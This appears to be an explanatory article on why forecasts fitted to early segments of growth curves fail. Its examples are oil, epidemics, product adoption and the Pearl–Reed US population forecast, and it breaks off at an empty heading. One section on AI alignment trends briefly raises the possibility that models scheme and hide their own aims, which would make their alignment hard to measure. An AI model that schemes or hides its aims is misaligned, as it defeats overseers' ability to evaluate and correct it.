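# Failed extrapolations from early segments of growth curves in epidemics, resources and technology

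## Growth curves and the problem of extending them

A growth curve records how a quantity increases over time, such as the population of a country, the number of people infected by a disease, or the yearly output of an oil field. Forecasters extrapolate by fitting a mathematical curve to the observations so far and reading later values off its continuation. They have done this since the nineteenth century, often with only an early segment, the part of the series before any bend or limit is visible. Some of their forecasts were close to the truth, but some of the best known missed by a wide margin. Extrapolating from an early segment is difficult because growth that will soon stop can look almost the same at the start as growth that will continue for decades.

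### Exponential and logistic growth

A quantity that grows exponentially increases by a constant percentage per unit of time, so it doubles at equal intervals. Hubbert (1956), a geologist at Shell, calculated in *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* that coal output in the United States grew by 6.6 percent a year from 1850 to 1910, doubling every 10.5 years, and that crude oil output grew by 7.9 percent a year from 1880 to 1930, doubling every 8.7 years. Exponential growth appears as a straight line on semilogarithmic paper, where equal vertical distances represent equal multiplications. Hubbert's plots stayed close to such a line until about 1910 for coal and 1930 for oil, then fell sharply below it.

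The exponential trends could not continue indefinitely, because ten doublings multiply a quantity by about a thousand. The United States produced 100 million barrels of oil in 1903. If production had kept doubling every 8.7 years, it would have reached 100 billion barrels a year by about 1990. That one year's production would have used up two-thirds of the 150 billion barrels that Hubbert took to be the most the country could ever yield.

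The logistic curve is a simple description of growth toward a limit. In an invented town of 1,000 households, ten own a new kind of appliance. Owners show it to their neighbors, and at first each owner persuades about one more household a year to buy one, so ownership doubles annually. As the appliance spreads, more of the neighbors already have one, and the growth rate falls. The table compares this town with one where ownership keeps doubling.

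| Year | Owners if doubling continues | Owners under logistic growth | New owners that year (logistic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | – |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| 2 | 40 | 39 | 19 |
| 3 | 80 | 75 | 36 |
| 4 | 160 | 139 | 64 |
| 5 | 320 | 244 | 105 |
| 6 | 640 | 393 | 149 |
| 7 | 1,280 | 564 | 171 |
| 8 | 2,560 | 721 | 157 |
| 9 | 5,120 | 838 | 117 |
| 10 | 10,240 | 912 | 74 |
| 11 | 20,480 | 954 | 42 |
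| 12 | 40,960 | 976 | 22 |

The logistic column follows the formula 1,000 / (1 + 99 × 2^(−t)), where t is the year. The rule behind it is easier to read in the form that Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, give for logistic curves in general:

growth per unit of time = k × y × (1 − y/L)

Here y is the current level, k is the growth rate at the very start, and L is the ceiling, where the curve flattens. (Other writers call the ceiling the asymptote, the saturation level or the carrying capacity.) The factor in brackets is the fraction of the ceiling not yet reached. With ten owners it equals 0.99, so a logistic curve is almost exponential at first. With 500 owners it has fallen to 0.5, and the town is gaining about 173 owners a year. With 900 it is 0.1, and the gain has dropped to about 62. Anything that slows growth as the quantity rises is called damping,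 and in the logistic equation the bracketed factor is the only source of it.

Yearly growth rises until the town has 500 owners, between years 6 and 7, and then falls. The point where growth peaks is called the inflection point. In a logistic curve it lies at half the ceiling, so a forecaster who knew that the process was logistic and had seen it pass this point could find the ceiling by doubling the level there. This method doesn't work for S-shaped curves, or sigmoids, in general because, as Sandberg and colleagues point out, they have no fixed relation between the level at the inflection point and the ceiling. The Gompertz curve, for example, has its inflection point at about 37 percent of its ceiling.

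### Totals and rates

The total number of owners traces an S on a graph. The number of new owners per year, shown in the last column of the table, climbs to 171 and then falls, forming a bell. Each yearly figure is the difference between two successive totals. In calculus terms, the bell is the derivative of the S, and the area under the bell up to any date equals the growth in the total up to that date. The bell therefore peaks where the S has its inflection point. For example, a forecast that oil production will peak in a certain year is equivalent to a forecast that cumulative production will reach its inflection point that year.

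Forecasts of population and of COVID-19 have mostly worked with totals (a population is a running total of births and arrivals, less deaths and departures), while forecasts of oil and of AIDS have worked with rates. Hubbert used rates because production of a finite resource starts at zero and must return to zero when the resource is gone, and the area under the curve cannot exceed the amount originally in the ground. A geological estimate of that amount let him consider only curves that enclosed the right area, so he did not have to infer the ceiling on total production from the bend of the production figures.

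Where a forecaster has no such estimate, totals are more convenient. Sandberg and colleagues consider them nearly always better for fitting, because the calculation is more stable. Totals also make a fit look better than it is. A running total of new cases can never go down, and each day's total contains all the earlier ones, so the points line up smoothly even when the daily counts fluctuate.

It is not always obvious whether the cumulative total or the rate should follow an S-curve. In his contribution to the survey *Forecasting* (2020), Theodore Modis, a forecasting consultant who has worked with logistic curves for decades, argues that the logistic curve suits cumulative sales of a new product because the market will eventually fill up. In his view, it does not suit the cumulative total of something that will stay for a long time, such as smoking or Internet use, because that total has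 no natural end. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many people fitted S-curves to cumulative infections, which worked for some countries and failed for others. Modis found that in most of the United States, the number of infections per day rose in an S-curve twice between March and July 2020, each time to a plateau. While the daily count stays on a plateau, the cumulative total keeps rising in a straight line and shows no sign of a ceiling.

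Words like "slowing" can also mislead when applied to a rate, because the rate's own curve can bend more than once. Hubbert judged that American crude oil production stopped growing exponentially about 1930 and passed an inflection point about 1952, after which the yearly increases shrank. Production peaked in 1970 (Deming, 2023, *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory*), so in one sense it was "slowing" for forty years before it fell.

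### Fitting the past and forecasting the future

Suppose someone has counted the town's owners only in years 0 to 3. An exponential curve with growth of 96 percent a year fits all four counts to within one household. Extended to year 10, the curve gives more than 8,000 owners in a town of 1,000 households. This forecast is obviously absurd only because everyone knows how many households there are. With a new epidemic or technology, the forecaster is usually trying to find out what the ceiling is.

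Sandberg and colleagues distinguish backcasting from forecasting. In backcasting, the analyst fits a curve to a complete series, and sigmoids do this impressively well. But as the statistician Rob Hyndman writes in a passage quoted in SAS's *Rob Hyndman on measuring forecast accuracy* (2016), "A model that fits the data well does not necessarily forecast well." In forecasting, the analyst has only part of the series and is missing all the later points, including those that would have shown growth slowing. An early segment contains plenty of information about the growth rate but very little about the ceiling or the inflection point.

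An analyst can test for this without waiting for the future by running a hindcast, which means fitting the method to the older part of a series, forecasting the later part, and scoring the forecast against what happened. *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, a section of the textbook by Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos, recommends holding back about 20 percent of the data, and ideally a period at least as long as the longest forecast needed. Tátrai and Várallyay (2020), in *COVID-19 epidemic outcome predictions based on logistic fitting*, did something similar in the first months of the pandemic. For outbreaks that had already leveled off, they fitted a logistic curve to the first ten days of data, then the first eleven, then twelve, and so on, and tracked how the estimates changed with each added day.

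A good score in a hindcast still deserves some suspicion. An analyst who tries enough methods on the same data will find one that would have worked, even if only by luck. Success on the later part of an old series also doesn't show how the method will perform if the process changes afterward.

A regime change is a change in the process that produces the data, such as a lockdown, a new drilling method or a new way of training an AI model. Damping, by contrast, is part of the process from the start, even while it is too weak to notice. The oil history of Illinois is an example of a regime change. Hubbert describes a first wave of discovery that began about 1905, when prospectors had only the surface geology to go by. Within about five years they had found most of what this method could find, and production from those fields declined for the next 25 years, with no new discoveries. A bell curve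 fitted in 1935 would have shown an industry close to its end. Exploration with the seismograph began in 1937, and by 1940 the state had reached a second, considerably higher peak.

Modis (2024), in *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics*, fitted a bell curve to monthly American oil production. The curve matched the data closely until about 2008, when cumulative output had reached 80 percent of the fitted ceiling. Then hydraulic fracturing, which frees oil by cracking the rock that holds it, sent production steeply upward. Modis treats fracking as a separate process with its own logistic curve. He puts the uncertainty of the ceiling at 2.8 percent either way for conventional oil, which is 85 percent of the way along its curve, and at 30 percent either way for fracking, which is 30 percent along. Splitting the series gives two excellent fits, but a forecaster in 2007 could not have done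 this because there was no second series to split off.

### Two opposite errors

Forecasts from early segments fail when the forecaster either underestimates growth, by placing the bend too early or the ceiling too low, or overestimates it, by assuming that it will go on for too long.

The choice of curve strongly affects which error is likely. A logistic curve has a ceiling, so the fitting program has to put one somewhere. Modis warns in his survey contribution that a fitted S-curve will flatten "as early and as low" as the procedure allows, and that noisier data make this worse. Sandberg and colleagues see the same pattern in published forecasts, which tend to put the inflection point close to the date of the forecast. Their examples include decades of announcements that world oil production was about to peak, made while production kept rising, and COVID-19 forecasts that consistently underestimated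 the size of outbreaks.

Fitting an exponential curve, or a straight line on semilogarithmic paper, carries the opposite risk, because nothing in the model can slow growth. The forecast of 8,000 owners in the invented town was an error of this kind, as were the postwar forecasts of nuclear power and aircraft speed. Both kinds of error can start from the same data. Allowing for a few miscounted households, the town's record of 10, 20, 39 and 75 owners by year 3 is consistent with a ceiling of a few hundred, a ceiling of a million, or no ceiling at all. The choice among these depends on what the forecaster believes about the process, even if that belief is never stated.

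### Trends in AI behavior and the evidence on extrapolation

AI developers and researchers have begun to read trends from short series of misbehavior rates, which they compare across successive model generations. A misbehavior rate is the share of test runs in which a model shows a stated unwanted behavior, such as deception. Leike (2026), who leads alignment research at Anthropic, reports in *Alignment is not solved* that in automated audits the company's models became much better aligned, or closer to acting as their developers intended, from Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in May 2025 through Sonnet 4.5 in September to Opus 4.5 in November. He calls the problem increasingly solvable but adds that there is no guarantee of how things will go. *AI has been a race to the bottom towards alignment*, a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, also describes a striking trend over 2025. *The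 state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, reports that more capable models are better aligned on several measures and gives reason to hope that researchers can keep improving them. It adds that if models start to scheme, hiding aims of their own, researchers will find it hard even to measure their alignment, which would amount to a regime change. Three release dates also give little data for testing a forecast, because holding back the last for a hindcast leaves only two points, and a straight line fits any two points perfectly.

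Several kinds of evidence help in judging how far to trust such a trend. Mathematical analysis and simulation can establish what an early segment could reveal even under ideal conditions, when the analyst knows the form of the curve and how noisy the data are. Real forecasters seldom know either, and case histories show what they assumed instead and what happened as a result. But people retell spectacular failures more often than dull successes, so famous cases are a poor guide to how often extrapolation fails. Tests that run the same methods over hundreds or thousands of series, chosen without regard to outcome, are a better guide, although their results hold only for similar series. The AI data bear most directly on the question, but they are the shortest series of all, and the developers who collect them keep changing both the models and the tests.

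## What mathematics and simulation say about early segments

Mathematicians can write down a growth process in full, keep only its first part, and work out how much a forecaster could learn from that part. Sandberg and colleagues do this for S-shaped curves in general, and they explain why a forecaster can learn much more about the growth rate than about the ceiling from an early segment.

### The growth equation

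Their argument starts from the logistic equation, but with a general damping term H(y) in place of the factor 1 − y/L, so that it covers many other S-curves too:

y' = k · H(y) · y

As before, y is the current level and k is the initial growth rate, while y' is the growth per unit of time. H equals 1 when y is close to zero and falls as y rises. In a logistic curve it falls in a straight line, but in other processes H may have quite a different shape.

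The ceiling is the level at which H reaches zero, and the inflection point comes where the product H(y) · y is greatest. Both depend on H at levels the quantity has not yet reached. An analyst can calculate H at levels already observed by rearranging the equation to H = y'/(k · y). In an early segment, however, H is close to 1 for every S-curve, and measurement errors in y and y' easily hide the small difference from 1. Errors of a fixed size, such as ten cases either way, hide it more than errors proportional to the count, because early counts are small.

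### Two curves with different ceilings

Suppose two epidemics follow logistic curves. Each begins with one case and grows at k = 0.2 a day, so cases at first double about every three and a half days. One epidemic levels off at 1,000 cases and the other at 10,000.

| Day | Total cases, ceiling 1,000 | Total cases, ceiling 10,000 | Second total divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.71 | 2.72 | 1.002 |
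| 10 | 7.34 | 7.38 | 1.006 |
| 15 | 19.7 | 20.0 | 1.017 |
| 20 | 51.8 | 54.3 | 1.05 |
| 25 | 129 | 146 | 1.13 |
| 30 | 288 | 388 | 1.35 |
| 40 | 749 | 2,297 | 3.07 |
| 60 | 994 | 9,421 | 9.48 |

On day 15 the totals differ by a third of a case. A forecaster would need counts accurate to better than 2 percent to notice this, and an almost exact value for the growth rate, k. Lowering k in the larger epidemic by about half a percent, from 0.2 to 0.1989, would bring its total on day 15 to 19.7 as well, and keep it within 0.6 percent of the smaller one on every earlier day, even though its ceiling is ten times higher.

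Extending the wrong curve hardly affects short forecasts. A forecast made this way from day 15 is off by about 5 percent at day 20 and by a factor of more than nine at day 60.

### Damping that leaves no early trace

The early segment of a logistic curve contains faint information about the ceiling, and three measurements without any error would determine the whole curve. Statisticians call a parameter identifiable if data can determine it, and they distinguish two senses of the word. *A comparative study of simulation-based inference methods for epidemic models* calls a parameter structurally identifiable if unlimited and perfect observations would determine it uniquely. *Think before you fit* (2025) explains that practical identifiability concerns whether an analyst can learn the parameter from real data. The ceiling of a logistic curve is structurally identifiable, but it is barely identifiable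 in practice from a noisy early segment.

For some other S-curves, the ceiling is not identifiable from early data in either sense. Sandberg and colleagues give this example:

H(y) = min(1, 2 − 2y/L)

The formula takes the smaller of the two values. Below half the ceiling, that value is always 1, so there is no damping and growth is exactly exponential. At half the ceiling, damping begins abruptly and the curve passes its inflection point. If the two epidemics followed this rule, their totals would be identical until each reached 500 cases, on day 31. The smaller epidemic would then begin to slow while the larger kept doubling. A forecaster could not distinguish them before day 31, even with infinitely many exact measurements. A business that grows freely until it runs short of a raw material might behave roughly like this.

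Two growth curves can also match early on and then diverge without a sudden limit. Sandberg and colleagues also simulated a contagion, person by person, in a population of two groups, one with 10 percent of the people and the other with 90 percent. In one version, 30 percent of the small group and 80 percent of the large group were immune, and everyone who caught the disease became infectious after a day. In the other, 10 percent of the small group and nobody in the large group was immune, but people in the large group took ten days to become infectious. The two curves of total cases coincided for about 18 days, and during that time a forecaster who had only the case counts would have had no reason to predict different outcomes. The curves then diverged sharply. The disease could infect at most about 25 percent of the population in the first version and 99 percent in the second.

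Sandberg and colleagues chose the settings, so the example does not show that such coincidences are common. But it illustrates a practical problem, because many real populations consist of groups that behave differently. In the standard account of how a technology spreads, innovators and early adopters buy first, a majority follows, and laggards come last. The ceiling includes sales to all the groups, but early sales figures come only from the first two. If the later groups behave differently, those figures contain no information about where sales will level off.

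An analyst can still get a definite answer by assuming that the curve is logistic. Sandberg and colleagues call the result "spurious certainty" because its precision comes from the choice of formula. A close fit does not justify that choice. Sandberg and colleagues quote a 1998 study by Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam, who simulated series from known processes and found that measures of fit were a poor guide to which process had produced the data.

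Some of this uncertainty remains even when the data reach the inflection point. Sandberg and colleagues plot four curves that are identical up to that point but differ in how steeply H falls afterwards. The curve with the steepest fall has a ceiling about a third lower than that of the logistic curve.

### When the ceiling becomes visible

How well observations determine a parameter depends on how much a small change in the parameter would alter them. In the epidemic with a ceiling of 1,000, a growth rate 1 percent higher would raise the day-15 total by 3 percent, more than multiplying the ceiling by ten would. By day 60, the same increase in the growth rate would change the total by less than 0.1 percent, while a ceiling 1 percent higher would raise it by almost 1 percent.

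In *Supplementary Algorithms and Figures from Inference-based assessment of parameter identifiability*, Daly, Gavaghan and colleagues (2018) study how to infer the parameters of biological models from experimental data. According to Sandberg and colleagues, Daly's group calculated how sensitive an S-shaped growth model is to its parameters. They found that data from before roughly the inflection point are informative about the parameter k but nearly useless for estimating the ceiling, while later data determine the ceiling well and add little about k.

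Sandberg and colleagues show the same process by mapping the fitting error for each combination of ceiling and inflection date. At first, a very wide range of combinations fits the data about equally well. As observations accumulate, this range narrows to a long trench of low error, where higher ceilings go with later inflection points. The two epidemics above would lie in such a trench, one with its inflection point on day 35 and the other on day 46. The trench shrinks to a single point only when the data cover enough of the bend.

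### How small errors grow

Prasse, Achterberg and Van Mieghem, three researchers at Delft University of Technology, put numbers on the difficulty during the COVID-19 pandemic. They showed that forecasting with a logistic curve is ill-conditioned, a mathematical term for problems in which a small error in the input produces a large error in the answer. Prasse, Achterberg and Van Mieghem (2022), in *Accuracy of predicting epidemic outbreaks*, start from a formula for the logistic curve through three equally spaced observations, y1, y2 and y3:

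L = y1 + (y2 − y1)² / (y2 · Φ), where Φ = y2/y3 − y1/y2

The term Φ measures how much growth slowed between the first interval and the second. It is zero if the growing quantity multiplied by the same factor in both intervals, as in exponential growth. Because Φ is in the denominator, the calculated ceiling grows without limit as Φ approaches zero. If growth sped up, Φ is negative and no logistic curve passes through the points.

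In the epidemic with a ceiling of 1,000, the case totals on days 0, 7.5 and 15 are 1, 4.47 and 19.71. The total grew by a factor of 4.47 in the first interval and 4.41 in the second, and the estimate of the ceiling depends entirely on the difference between those two factors. The next table shows the formula's estimates when the first two totals are exact and the last is slightly wrong.

| Error in the day-15 total | Calculated ceiling |
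|---|---|
| 2 percent too low | 369 |
| 1 percent too low | 541 |
| None | 1,000 |
| 1 percent too high | 5,990 |
| 2 percent too high | No logistic curve fits |

Prasse and colleagues express this sensitivity as a condition number, the factor by which a small error in the last observation is multiplied in the estimated ceiling. They calculated it for a curve with a growth rate of 0.5 a day and an inflection point on day 15. On day 5, a third of the way to the inflection point, the factor was more than 10,000. This overstates the problem, because the quantity was then below 1 percent of its ceiling and a typical error would also be tiny. Still, a count 1 percent too low on that day would cut the estimated ceiling by about three-quarters, and if the count were 1 percent too high, no logistic curve would fit. An earlier report, *Fundamental Limits of Predicting Epidemic Outbreaks* (2020), used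 a curve with its inflection point on day 10. Halfway to that point, the factor was still in the hundreds. A count 1 percent too low would reduce the estimated ceiling by about a fifth, and one 1 percent too high would raise it by about a third.

Both calculations are best cases because they put an error in only one of the three observations and assume that the epidemic is logistic and that people's behavior never changes. Prasse and colleagues expect real epidemics to be harder to forecast, and they don't expect more complicated models to help. They cite similar findings by Castro and colleagues, whose richer epidemic model matched past data well but could not forecast reliably.

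Their rule of thumb is that nobody can predict the outbreak accurately beyond the short term while total infections lie on a straight line on a semilogarithmic plot. Φ makes the rule more precise, and forecasters can calculate it from past data alone. If Φ has increased since last week and the process is roughly logistic, forecasters can trust this week's estimate of the ceiling more than last week's.

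### Why fitted curves tend to bend too soon

Errors in forecasts from early data tend to fall on one side of the truth, so averaging the forecasts doesn't cancel them out. Sandberg and colleagues fitted logistic curves to a simulated contagion at successive dates, and the estimated inflection point kept moving forward with the forecast date until the real one, around day 20. They also found that early estimates of the ceiling tend toward twice the current level. These are the same error, because a logistic curve with its inflection point today must level off at twice today's value.

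The table of miscounts suggests one reason why estimates of the ceiling tend to be too low. When the last count is too low, growth seems to have slowed and the formula gives a modest, believable ceiling, but when the last count is too high, the formula gives an enormous ceiling or none at all. A forecaster who throws out absurd results, or uses a program that has to return a finite number, will mostly keep estimates that are too low.

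There is also a statistical argument for guessing that the ceiling is twice the current level. A forecaster who knows only that the ceiling is above the current level might assume a 1/m chance that it is more than m times that level. The chance that it is more than twice the current level is then one half, so the median guess is twice that level. Sandberg and colleagues call this reasonable in a sense, but they point out that an S-curve spends most of its time near the bottom or the top, so a forecaster is least likely to be at the halfway point. The smaller epidemic above stays below 100 cases for more than 23 days but takes only four days to grow from 400 to 600.

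Marketing researchers found a similar bias in the Bass model, a standard S-curve for sales of new products in which some people buy independently and others imitate earlier buyers. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, noted that estimated ceilings often lie close to the last observed total. Even when they used the Bass model to simulate the data, so that the formula was correct, the estimated ceiling could be 20 percent too low under conditions typical of marketing. The bias depended on the noise in the data, the number of data points, and the distance between the last point and the true ceiling. For twelve real innovations, each 10 percent increase in observed adopters came with a roughly 5 percent increase in the estimated market size. Adding parameters to make the model more flexible caused the estimates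 to drift more.

Early data can also make the estimated ceiling too high. If damping begins late and abruptly, as in the piecewise example, accurate early data look exponential, and the fit will give a ceiling that is far too high or no ceiling at all. *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates* reports, from simulated data and twelve real adoption series, that early estimates of the ceiling were higher than later ones when the bell curve of new adopters had a longer right tail than the Bass model allows, and lower when the longer tail was on the left.

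Sandberg and colleagues suggest that a forecaster should normally treat an early estimate of the ceiling as a lower bound, and as an upper bound only if damping grows fast from the very beginning. They don't derive this rule, and it fails for some curves. The Gompertz curve has strong damping from the start, so under this rule a logistic fit should overestimate its ceiling. But three exact readings from a Gompertz curve with a ceiling of 1, the last at its inflection point, can give a logistic ceiling of only 0.53. A forecaster who doesn't know the shape of the damping cannot safely assume which way the estimate is wrong.

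### What outside knowledge can add

These results concern what can be inferred from a series of numbers alone. They do not show how often real forecasts fail, because the researchers chose the curves and the noise, and real forecasters may know things about the process that are not in the series. Sandberg and colleagues consider such knowledge the main remedy, other than abandoning fitted S-curves.

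A small simulation tested whether knowing the growth rate improves estimates of the ceiling. The true curve was logistic, with a ceiling of 1 and a growth rate of 1. Each run used five readings from before the inflection point, the last at 27 percent of the ceiling. The readings included random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, which was larger than the first three true values. The ceiling was then estimated by Bayesian updating, which starts from a range of possible values and reweights them according to how well they explain the data. Over 500 runs, the estimated ceiling averaged 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known.

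The setup helped keep the average error to 12 percent despite such poor data. The procedure started by giving all ceilings between 0 and 2 equal probability, so it could never produce an estimate above 2, and a forecaster who ignored the data and picked the middle of the range would have been exactly right. Knowing the growth rate also helped less than the averages suggest. Sandberg and colleagues give standard deviations of 0.14 without it and 0.19 with it. If these describe the spread between repetitions, knowing the growth rate removed most of the bias but left the typical error of a single estimate about the same.

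Knowing the ceiling is more useful, because the forecaster then only has to estimate the timing. Sometimes a limit follows from logic, as when a disease cannot infect more people than there are. In a simple model where everyone mixes at random, infections start to decline once a share 1 − 1/R₀ of the population has been infected, where R₀ is the number of people each case infects at the outset. That share is one half for an R₀ of 2 and two-thirds for an R₀ of 3. Early in the outbreak of a new disease, though, estimates of R₀ are very uncertain.

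A ceiling estimated from the same early data cannot replace one known independently. Sandberg and colleagues discuss a rule of thumb from *COVID-19 epidemic outcome predictions based on logistic fitting* that forecasts become reliable once the total has passed a third of the ceiling. To apply it, a forecaster must already know the ceiling, and the country forecasts in that paper put it much too low. A forecaster who underestimates the ceiling will think the outbreak is further along than it is and use the rule to trust a forecast too early.

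If forecasters know that growth will slow down in the same way as it sped up, they can draw the second half of the S-curve by rotating the first half 180 degrees. They need data up to the inflection point to do this, so knowing that the curve is symmetric does not help them predict when that point will come.

*Think before you fit* recommends collecting other kinds of data when the existing ones leave a parameter undetermined. In the two-group contagion, blood tests for immunity would have distinguished the two versions long before day 18, although the case counts could not. Laboratory scientists can also repeat an experiment, which someone forecasting a country's population or oil output cannot do. Sandberg and colleagues cite a study of microbes in a bioreactor by Seagren, Kim and Smets, who found that a single run could determine all the parameters of their growth model only from a narrow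 range of starting conditions, so experimenters needed several batches.

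## The Pearl–Reed forecast of United States population

In *On the Rate of Growth of the Population of the United States* (1920), the biologist Raymond Pearl and the statistician Lowell Reed, both at Johns Hopkins University, fitted a logistic curve to the thirteen censuses from 1790 to 1910 and concluded that the country's population would level off at about 197 million. For thirty years their forecasts stayed within 4 percent of the census counts. After 1950 the population grew faster than they had forecast, and in the 1960s it passed 197 million.

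### Earlier population forecasts

Forecasters had already both overestimated and underestimated population growth. Pflaumer describes one overestimate in *Forecasting the U.S. Population with the Gompertz Growth Curve*. In 1775 E. Wigglesworth, a clergyman and Harvard professor, observed that the population of the American colonies doubled about every 25 years. Starting from 2.5 million people, he forecast 640 million for 1975, about three times the actual number.

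The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst, who named the logistic curve, erred in the other direction by setting Belgium's population ceiling too low. Shulman (1997), in *Using Original Sources to Teach the Logistic Equation*, reprints his argument that a population grows by a constant percentage until good land becomes hard to find, and more slowly after that. His example of unhindered growth was the United States from 1790 to 1840. For Belgium he calculated a ceiling of 6.6 million people, which rose to 9.4 million two years later when he tried a different damping term. Both curves matched the Belgian data of his day, according to Nautilus' *Will the Earth Ever Fill Up?* (2015), but Belgium had 11 million people by 2015. Verhulst doubted these figures himself. After he died in 1849, his work fell into obscurity for more than 70 years, and Pearl and Reed arrived at the same equation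 independently.

### The curve of 1920

Pearl and Reed expected a ceiling because the country's land area was fixed. They proposed that growth in a limited area is proportional to the population already there and to "the still unutilized potentialities of population support". In a thinly settled country, they argued, people have many children and urge friends abroad to join them. As the country fills up, these forces weaken. This hypothesis leads to the logistic equation, and with constants from the census the curve is:

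y = 197.27 / (1 + 67.32 × e^(−0.0313x))

Here y is the population in millions and x is the number of years since 1780. The curve has its inflection point in about 1914, at 98.6 million people. The last census Pearl and Reed used was from 1910, so they had no data from after the inflection point.

The country's fixed area gave Pearl and Reed a reason to think its population had a ceiling, but their equation contains nothing about soil, harvests or food. The figure of 197 million came in effect from only three census counts, because the curve passes exactly through those of 1790, 1850 and 1910. The population grew by a factor of 5.90 in the first sixty years and by 3.97 in the next sixty. From these three counts, the three-point formula of Prasse and colleagues gives a ceiling of 197.27 million.

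The slowdown was so large that small counting errors hardly affected the estimated ceiling. If the 1910 count had been 1 percent higher, the ceiling would have risen by only 3 percent. The risk was in assuming that growth was logistic and would stay so. There was already some reason to doubt this, because percentage growth falls continuously on a logistic curve, but the population had grown by 20.7 percent in the 1890s and 21.0 percent in the 1900s.

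Pearl and Reed called it "the height of presumption" to try to predict the population accurately a thousand years ahead. But they thought that a real law of population growth should give a rough idea of it even that far ahead, as long as no cataclysm intervened.

### The forecasts against the census

Pearl, Reed and Kish (1940), in *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940*, listed the values of the original curve up to the year 2100 and added a new curve, fitted to all the censuses through 1940. The table compares both with the census. Its counts up to 1940 come from their article and the later ones from Pflaumer. (The later counts include Alaska and Hawaii, which hold less than 1 percent of the population.)

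| Year | Census (millions) | 1920 curve (millions) | Error | 1940 curve (millions) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 105.7 | 107.4 | +1.6% | – | – |
| 1930 | 122.8 | 122.4 | −0.3% | – | – |
| 1940 | 131.4 | 136.3 | +3.7% | – | – |
| 1950 | 151.3 | 148.7 | −1.8% | 143.8 | −5.0% |
| 1960 | 179.3 | 159.2 | −11.2% | 153.0 | −14.7% |
| 1970 | 203.2 | 167.9 | −17.4% | 160.4 | −21.1% |
| 1980 | 226.6 | 174.9 | −22.8% | 166.3 | −26.6% |
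| 2000 | 281.4 | 184.7 | −34.4% | 174.3 | −38.1% |

The error of only 0.3 percent in 1930, twenty years after the last data point, was weak evidence for the ceiling, though it must have looked like strong support for the curve at the time. A logistic curve is nearly straight around its inflection point, so a straight line, which has no ceiling, would have done almost as well for several decades. Adding 16 million people a decade, the increase between 1900 and 1910, would have given forecasts that were 2 percent too high in 1920, 1 percent in 1930, 6 percent in 1940 and 3 percent in 1950. These errors are somewhat larger than Pearl and Reed's, but by 1960 the straight line would have given the better forecast, 4 percent too low, while theirs was 11 percent too low.

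The forecast for 1950 was also close partly because of luck. The curve implied that the population would grow by 13.9 million in the 1930s and 12.4 million in the 1940s. It actually grew by 8.6 million in the 1930s, during the Depression, and by more than 19 million in the 1940s. These two errors largely canceled out in the 1950 total. In the 1950s, the curve implied growth of 10.6 million, but the population grew by 28 million, and no earlier error offset the difference.

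### Later estimates of the ceiling

Pearl and Reed, with Joseph Kish, fitted a new curve by least squares to all sixteen censuses. The slow growth of the 1930s lowered the curve, which had a ceiling of 184 million and an inflection point moved back to about 1910. The new curve fitted past censuses better than the old one, with a typical deviation of 0.88 million people against 1.37 million, but its forecasts were worse for every later census.

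In simulations, data from beyond the inflection point give a good estimate of the ceiling. Pearl and his colleagues had three censuses from beyond that point in 1940, but their revised ceiling was further from the country's later population than their earlier one. The simulated growth process did not change, whereas the American birth rate fell and then rose sharply.

Later fits gave much higher ceilings. Texas A&M University's *U.S. Population Data* fits a logistic curve to the censuses from 1790 to 2000 and gives a ceiling of 442.5 million. The fitted curve starts at 7.8 million in 1790, twice the actual count, so it no longer matches the early history that had made the logistic so convincing. Pflaumer added the 2010 census and obtained a logistic ceiling of 485 million.

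| Censuses used | Logistic ceiling (millions) | Gompertz ceiling (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1790–1910 | 197 | 1,884 |
| 1790–1940 | 184 | 416 |
| 1790–2000 | 443 | 1,241 |
| 1790–2010 | 485 | 1,370 |

Different researchers produced the logistic figures using slightly different fitting methods, but that cannot explain gaps this large. With the data Pearl and Reed had in 1920, switching between two standard S-curves changed the estimated population ceiling almost tenfold.

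Pflaumer also ran a hindcast, fitting several curves to the censuses up to 1890, then up to 1900, and so on, and comparing each forecast with the later counts. The logistic forecasts were too low on average from all twelve starting dates. A parabola, which has no ceiling, did best. James Stevens, a physics professor in Maine, had proposed this curve in 1900. From the censuses of 1790 to 1880 he forecast 287.8 million people for the year 2000, about 2 percent too many. Pflaumer warns against generalizing from this result. The parabola gives 3.4 billion Americans in the year 2500.

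Pearl also had to raise his limit for world population. He first put it at 2 billion, which the world passed by 1930. Time's *Flattened Population* reported a later curve that leveled off at 2.6 billion. The world already had about 2.1 billion people at the time, and it had 6.1 billion by 2000.

### What the curve left out

Pearl and Reed considered immigration, but only as something that would decline as the country filled up. *The Population of the United States, 1790-1920* attributes about a third of the population increase in the two decades before the First World War to net migration. The war and restrictive laws then cut migration sharply, and laws can change in either direction regardless of population density. *Verhulst-type equation and the universal pattern for global population growth* attributes the population's later rise so far above the curve to the country's openness to migration.

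Births were an even larger surprise. In the 1940s more Americans married, they married younger, and women had more children. Davis, in *Implications of Prospective United States Population Growth in the 1960s*, calls the resulting growth "wholly unexpected". According to Business Insider, annual births rose from 2.9 million in 1945 to 4.3 million in 1959. A logistic curve allows temporary fluctuations around a declining growth rate, but a rise this large and long breaks the pattern the fit depends on.

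The amount of food a fixed area of land could supply was also rising within ten years of the forecast. Baker (1930), in *Population Trends in Relation to Land Utilization*, calculated that population growth and richer diets since before the war should have required about 70 million more acres of crops, but farmers had added only about 30 million. Cars and tractors had replaced more than seven million horses and mules, which freed over 20 million acres that had grown their feed, and farmers were producing more meat and milk from the same amount of feed.

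In 1995 the mathematician Joel Cohen extended this criticism to early estimates of human population limits in general, which treated the ceiling as constant and ignored invention. But letting the ceiling move does not make a forecast reliable. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues at the University of Illinois used an equation in which the ceiling rose with the population. According to Nautilus, the equation's solution became infinite in November 2026, a date they offered partly as a joke.

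### Criticism and Pearl's replies

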